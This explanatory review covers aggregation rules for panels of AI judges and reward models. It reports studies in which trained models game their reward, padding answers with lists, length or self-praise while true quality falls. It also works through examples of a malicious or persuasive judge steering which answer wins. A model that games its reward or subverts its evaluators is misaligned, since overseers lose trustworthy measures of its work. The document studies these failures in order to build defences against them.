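A developer who knows which judges repeat each other can account for this in the combining rule. Suppose three judges, each right 80% of the time, all vote yes, and both verdicts were equally likely beforehand. If the judges are independent, the probability that yes is correct is 98.5%. If the third judge always copies the second, its vote adds no evidence, and the probability is 94.1%.

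In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan extend this reasoning to judges that overlap only partly. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Let *xⱼ* be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 if it votes no. When the correct verdict is *y*, the probability of a set of votes is

$$P(x \mid y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} x_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} x_j x_k\Bigr)$$

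The number *hⱼ* describes how strongly judge *j* leans towards yes. The coupling *Wⱼₖ* is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote yes together, and negative if a yes from one makes a yes from the other less likely. If all the couplings are zero, the judges are independent and the log-odds rule is best. If the couplings are the same whether the correct verdict is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the fitted weights account for the dependence between judges. If the couplings differ between the two cases, the best rule also needs a term for each pair of judges that both vote yes.

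The paper uses an example with three judges to show the danger of ignoring couplings. Judges 1 and 3 share training data and instructions and usually agree, while judge 2 tends to differ from both. On one answer, judge 1 votes "no" and the others vote "yes". A calculation that uses every judge's exact error rates but assumes the judges err independently puts the probability of "yes" at 97%. The full model, which includes the couplings, puts the probability of "no" at 96%, because these votes are about 25 times as likely when the correct verdict is "no" as when it is "yes".

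The example is extreme, since judges 1 and 3 are usually wrong and the pattern occurs on only one answer in 400. Over all eight patterns, allowing for dependence between the judges raises accuracy from 83.8% to 86.2%. The best rule achieves this by always reversing judge 3's vote and ignoring the other two. A change in how judge 3 votes would therefore badly damage the panel's accuracy, as it would with any judge that outweighs the rest.

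The gains on real data were larger. Balasubramanian and colleagues combined the verdicts of ten judges without using any labels to fit the models:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both verdicts | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
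| Correctness of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These results weaken Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can get more than about two votes' worth of information out of a correlated panel. The effective number describes the variance of a plain average and does not limit rules that use the pattern of agreement. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an artificial case. Each judge votes yes half the time whatever the correct verdict is, but the judges mostly agree when the correct verdict is yes and vote independently when it is no. A single vote therefore carries no information, but in a large panel the amount of agreement reveals the correct verdict almost perfectly.

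The couplings also show that belonging to the same model family is only a rough sign of shared errors. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus were the most strongly coupled pair on all three tasks, but on summaries, the two DeepSeek models were slightly less coupled than the average pair from different companies.

CARE, the method by Zhao and colleagues, looks for hidden causes instead of links between pairs. It assumes that scores depend on the answer's quality and on a few other properties, such as length, that sway many judges. For numerical scores, it works in four steps:

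1. It calculates how strongly each pair of judges' scores is related once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. It splits these relations into a few direct links between particular judges and a remainder that a small number of hidden factors can explain.
3. It takes the strongest hidden factor to be quality and treats the others as distractions.
4. It weights the judges by how closely their scores follow the quality factor.

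The third step is the weak point, because if length affects the judges' scores more than quality does, CARE's quality estimate will measure length instead. A small set of human ratings can reveal the error. The proof that CARE can separate the factors also assumes that the judges' sensitivities to them are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying each judge's sensitivity to quality by its sensitivity to length and adding up the products gives zero. If every judge gives better answers higher scores, length must then raise some judges' scores and lower others'. The proof tolerates small departures from this condition, but the departure is large if all judges favor long answers equally.

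Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges on 12 datasets. On the six with numerical scores, it had the lowest error of the rules they tried. The largest reduction they report is 26.8%, relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback; relative to the plain mean, the reduction was 9%. A second version, for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, uses three-way patterns of agreement. One or the other version was the most accurate rule on five of six such datasets, but the wrong version can be less accurate than a majority vote. On SHP, a set of human preferences, the first version was right 54.3% of the time, the second 69.5% and a majority vote 62.6%.

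The main comparisons for CARE and the Ising model do not include a single judge as a baseline, so they do not show whether either method beats the best judge on the panel, which Kohli found hard to do. They also do not include a judge that starts failing after the method is fitted. Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on an existing set of answers with added decorations or fake citations, and CARE's scores changed less than the mean score did, but the judges already had this weakness when CARE was fitted.

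### Judges that read each other's verdicts

In some panels, the judges see each other's scores or argue about the answer before they reach a verdict. Acharya and colleagues point out that this deliberately makes the judges depend on one another, and they leave open whether such panels fail in the same way as panels that simply average their judges' scores.

Discussion can help when one judge has found an error that the others missed. But it also lets a bad judge influence the honest scores, and the median's protection depends on those scores. Suppose four honest judges start with 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a fifth insists on 0. In each round, every honest judge moves halfway towards the panel's mean.

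| Round | Honest scores | Mean of all five | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.60 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 5.80, 6.30, 6.30, 6.80 | 5.04 | 6.30 |
| 2 | 5.42, 5.67, 5.67, 5.92 | 4.54 | 5.67 |

With a pass mark of 6, the answer fails after two rounds even though the panel uses the median. The honest judges' average falls by a tenth each round, so a long enough discussion would bring it close to zero.

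If the honest judges moved towards the median instead, the median would stay at 7. Language models may not follow such a simple rule, and a persuasive false argument could move them further than a number would. The safest arrangement is to record every judge's score before the discussion. If the verdict changes afterwards, the developer can check whether the judges found a real error or followed one insistent member.

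### Counting faults that coincide

To find out how often judges fail alone, developers would have to record which judges fail on each answer and count how often two or more fail together. For unreadable replies, anyone can do this with the scores Acharya and colleagues published. Their 13 judges produced about 77 unreadable replies to the 1,000 answers in HelpSteer 2. If these failures were unrelated, only two or three answers would have more than one unreadable reply. A count of twenty, for example, would suggest a common cause. Unreadable replies appear as zeros in the data, so the count would have to exclude genuine zeros.

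For lasting faults, such as a change in strictness after an update, counting incidents makes more sense than counting answers. A developer could have every judge rescore the same trusted answers each week and, whenever one judge's scores shifted, note how many others shifted that week and which model, parser or instruction they had in common. Neither Kohli nor Acharya and colleagues report such a record. A developer would need 29 incidents in a row, each confined to one judge, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten affects several judges at once.

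## What happens when answers are selected or trained to score well

In most of the earlier examples, panels scored answers that nobody had selected or written to score well. When developers keep the highest-scoring of many answers or train a model on the score, they favour answers that the panel overrates, which leads to the overoptimisation described earlier. A fault that hardly changes the average score can then determine which answer scores highest.

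Suppose one judge in a panel of five gives five points too many to 1 answer in 1,000. If the panel takes the mean of its judges' scores, this raises its average score across all answers by 0.001 points. But if a developer generates 1,000 answers to one question, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the fault and gets a panel score one point too high. Training makes the problem worse, because a model rewarded with the extra point learns to write more answers of that kind.

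*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, reports that a weak medical judge had 10.3% false positives (criteria it wrongly marked as met) compared with a panel of stronger models. When a model trained on a weak medical judge's verdicts, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

### One malicious judge and a choice of answers

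Suppose four honest judges and one malicious judge score five answers from 0 to 10, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest panel score. Answer A is the best. The malicious judge picks a favourite from the other four, gives it a 10 and gives the rest a 0. The table shows A's panel score when the malicious judge gives it a 0, and the panel score each other answer would get as the favourite.

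| Answer | Honest scores | Malicious score | Mean | Median | Minimum | Second-lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 8, 9 | 0 | 6.6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 8 | 10 | 7.8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 4, 5, 9, 9 | 10 | 7.4 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 10 | 4.0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Under the mean, the malicious judge can make B, C or D win, because their honest averages are less than 2.5 points below A's, the limit derived earlier for a pair of answers. Under the median, it can make only C win, because two honest judges rate C very highly. Under the minimum, it can make any answer win, even E. The minimum stops a judge from raising an answer's result by overrating it, but the malicious judge only has to give the other answers low scores.

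Using the second-lowest score protects A in this example, but it wouldn't if one honest judge had also given A a low score. If A's honest scores were 5, 8, 9 and 9, the malicious judge's 0 would reduce A's panel score to 5, and B would win with 7.

A judge with an accidental flaw may overrate one answer and score the rest honestly. If the fifth judge does this and gives A an 8, A's minimum score is 8, and no answer the judge overrates can beat it. A also wins under the mean, with 8.2 against at most 7.8. But C still beats A under the median, by 9 to 8.

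More candidates give a malicious judge more choice. Suppose the answers' honest averages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. On average, about 6 of 10 candidates, 22 of 100 or 70 of 1,000 are within 2.5 points of the best, counting the best itself. Suppose also that the judge wants, for example, an answer that links to a particular website, and that 1% of answers do, regardless of quality. Its chance of finding one within 2.5 points of the best is about 1 in 20 with 10 candidates, 1 in 5 with 100 and nearly 1 in 2 with 1,000.

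### How much error a search can find

Honest judges' ordinary errors also become more harmful when a developer searches for the highest score. Afrin and Shihab analyse this for a panel that averages its scores. They put the judges on a common scale and describe judge *j*'s score for an answer as

$$s_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

Here *q* is the answer's quality. The offset *bⱼ* is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cannot affect which answer wins. The error *eⱼ* varies from answer to answer, so a search can exploit it.

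How much of this error survives averaging depends on the covariance of the judges' errors, which measures how far they rise and fall together. In a simple case, each error is the sum of a part *c* that all the judges share and a part *uⱼ* that belongs to one judge. For *n* judges, the variance of the mean's error and the expected variance of the scores within the panel are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{n-1}{n}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

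Disagreement between judges therefore reveals only the errors that averaging reduces. Suppose five judges share an error that is typically 1.5 points, and each also has an individual error that is typically 0.5 points. Their scores typically lie 0.45 points from their mean, but the mean is off by about 1.5. If the judges instead share no error and their individual errors are typically 1.5 points, their scores lie about 1.3 points from the mean, which is off by about 0.67.

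Afrin and Shihab then limit the damage when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of *K* answers. They assume that large errors in the panel's mean are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance *v*. The expected overstatement, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its quality, is at most

$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where *b̄* is the average offset. To prove this, they note that for any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error. This limits the expected largest error to (log *K*)/λ + λ*v*/2, which is smallest when λ = √(2 log *K*/*v*).

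The winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most 2√(2*v* log *K*) in expectation. The winner's panel score is at least as high as the best candidate's, so the shortfall cannot exceed the difference between their errors. That difference is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the candidates, which explains the factor of two.

For a panel of five judges who are each typically 1.5 points off, the limits on overstatement are as follows, leaving out the offset:

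| Candidates | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.44 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.49 | 3.99 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, but correlation raises it by 60%. It can also be too low when faults are rare. The judge that gives five extra points to 1 answer in 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the variance of the mean score. With that variance as *v*, the formula gives a limit of 0.12 points for the overstatement from this fault alone among 1,000 candidates, but the mean score of an affected answer rises by a full point. Afrin and Shihab warn that using the variance can give a far too optimistic limit when errors are adversarial or have heavy tails. The guarantee extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors stay centred and limited in the same way after each reaction. Repeated training can break that condition.

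In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. The limit on quality loss is therefore very loose even when its assumptions hold.

The comparison of six rules mentioned earlier used five reward models as judges and school mathematics problems with known answers. For each of 120 test problems, a small language model wrote 32 answers and the panel chose one. The panel chose a correct answer on 12 problems using the mean, on 11 using CARE, and on 13 using each of the minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on the error covariance. The best single judge chose a correct answer on 9. None of these differences from the mean is statistically clear. Only 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the test could detect only large differences. Afrin and Shihab did not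 test the median or include a faulty judge.

Using five judges instead of one helped more with overstatement than with the choice of answer. It reduced overstatement by 0.107 on the panel's scale and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points.

### What the panel's own scores cannot show

If all five judges give an answer an 8, the answer may deserve it, or it may deserve a 5 and contain something that adds three points to every judge's score. Both explanations fit the scores equally well. Afrin and Shihab prove that subtracting any amount from an answer's quality and adding it to every judge's error leaves all the scores and disagreements unchanged. A developer therefore needs outside evidence, or an assumption about how the errors arise, to measure a shared error.

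A stronger judge outside the panel is an imperfect substitute for trusted labels, because its own mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares. In one simulation, the true variance of the panel's error was 0.625, but the estimate from comparing the panel with one noisy outside judge was 1.626. A developer can correct this by using two outside judges with independent errors, calculating the panel's error relative to each, and taking the covariance of the two sets of errors. In the simulation, this gave an estimate of 0.623.

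Finding two such judges is difficult. On open-ended questions, the rankings by two outside reward models had a correlation of −0.21, so they tended to prefer opposite answers. On the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit from 80 pairs of answers, but the limit they got was no tighter than the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

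### What reward models from different starting points shared

Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023 had already shown that selection exposes differences between judges that look equally good. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each with five different seeds to produce 25 reward models. The 25 largest reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data for summaries, about 71%.

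The researchers then let one reward model choose the best of several summaries and had the others score its choice. The table gives the average scores for the largest models.

| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | From models with the same pretraining | From models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

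When there is only one summary to choose from, selection can't exploit a judge's errors, and the choosing model, models with the same pretraining and models with different pretraining all give the same score. When there are 64, the choosing model overrates its choice by 0.53 points relative to models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining overrate it by about half as much, so they are weaker checks on one another.

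Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models, singly and in ensembles of five, to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model then compared each pick with a summary from the original model. Picks by single reward models won 85.3% of these comparisons. Picks by the mean score of five models won 87.3% if the models shared pretraining and 90.0% if they did not. With different pretraining, the mean minus one standard deviation won 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. Whether the models shared pretraining thus mattered more than how their scores were combined, though no model in these ensembles was broken.

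Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the reward models. When the smallest ones were used to train a summarising model with only a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the referee's score fell to −1.78 for single reward models, −0.82 for the mean of five with different pretraining and −0.87 for their median. With a penalty three times as strong, the scores were −0.34 for the mean and −0.32 for the median. Strengthening the penalty therefore helped much more than switching between the mean and the median.

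Some errors remained because every member made them. The assistant learned to write lists, which appeared in about 8% of the human preference data but in roughly half of its answers after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers no longer resemble the data the models were trained on.

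In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. This worked about as well as three separate models and needed fewer computing resources. But the three outputs share one model, so they count as a single source of faults.

### Training against several language-model judges

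Newer experiments with language-model judges also show that averaging does not stop a model from exploiting weaknesses the judges share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems without using the true answers. Four models, including the one in training, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of their estimates. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

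Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities lets one strong objection lower the average sharply. An evaluator that gives an answer a probability of 0.001 lowers it by 1.7, compared with 0.17 for a probability of 0.5. The collapse still happened, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. In a run with a single evaluator, showing that evaluator the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

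In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The model scored 0.296 when trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores, 0.338 when trained on DeepSeek-V3.1's, and only 0.307 when trained on their mean. The researchers then used the judges' disagreement to filter the training signal. When the two scores for an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, they replaced its reward with the average for the other answers to the same question, so that the answer had no influence on training. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the result to 0.347.

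The size of the gain is uncertain. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the score was 0.314 with no answers ignored, 0.273 with 2% ignored, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. These jumps probably reflect chance differences between training runs. The confidence intervals for this test don't account for those differences because they were calculated by resampling the questions. On science questions, where the researchers repeated the training five times, their best method had no statistically significant lead over the best single judge.

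Excluding answers from training when the judges disagree would stop a model from exploiting a large error by one judge. But it would also let a malicious judge remove any good answer by giving it a low score. Liu and colleagues note that the filter could discard cases in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses.

### The missing test with one faulty judge

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model against several honest judges and one deliberately faulty one and compares the mean, median and minimum of their scores. Acharya and colleagues injected faults, but they measured the error on fixed answers, so no answer could adapt to a fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against a single judge and uses a panel of three only to measure how much that judge was fooled. Afrin and Shihab list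 a comparison of the mean and the minimum in training but did not run it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a biased judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight settings, the model began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. The total reward then kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

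The model usually found the bonus sooner when the feature was already common in good answers. An accidental bias towards such a feature, such as a confident tone, may therefore be easier to exploit than a bias towards an arbitrary feature.

Wang and colleagues added the bonus directly to the score, so their results do not show how much an honest majority would help. To see how the incentive depends on the rule, suppose a faulty fifth judge gives a 10 to any answer with the feature. The table shows how much the feature adds to the panel's score, depending on what that judge gives the answer without it.

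| Honest scores | Faulty judge's score without the feature | Gain under the mean | Gain under the median | Gain under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, 3, 8, 8 | 5 | 1.0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 8, 8 | 0 | 2.0 | 5 | 3 |

Using the panel's minimum score removes the incentive to include the feature that the faulty judge rewards, provided that judge only overrates answers. If the judge gives zero to every answer without the feature, the minimum makes the feature almost compulsory. The median removes the incentive when the honest judges agree, but training on it may push the model towards answers that split them, because the feature raises the score of those answers. The mean always gives some incentive, but never more than two points.

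Testing selection would take little compute because it needs no training. Researchers could collect five judges' scores for many candidate answers to problems with known solutions, replace one judge's scores with malicious ones, and count how often each rule for combining scores still selects a correct answer. Suppose exactly one of two rules is right on 10% of the problems, and the better rule is right on six out of ten of those. The better rule then leads by two percentage points, and researchers would need about 1,900 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead.

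For training, researchers could extend Wang and colleagues' experiment to four honest judges from different model families and one biased judge. They would train the same model on the mean, the median, the second-lowest score and the minimum, with several runs for each rule and some runs without a fault. In some runs the biased judge would only overrate answers with the feature, and in others it would also give zeros to answers without it. If training on the median produced the same true accuracy as the mean without a fault, and higher accuracy with either kind of bias, the median would be the better training target. If accuracy fell during training on the median while the honest judges' scores moved further apart, the model would have learned to exploit the fact that one judge can shift the median more when the others disagree. The mean's smaller but constant incentive to include the feature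 might then be safer.
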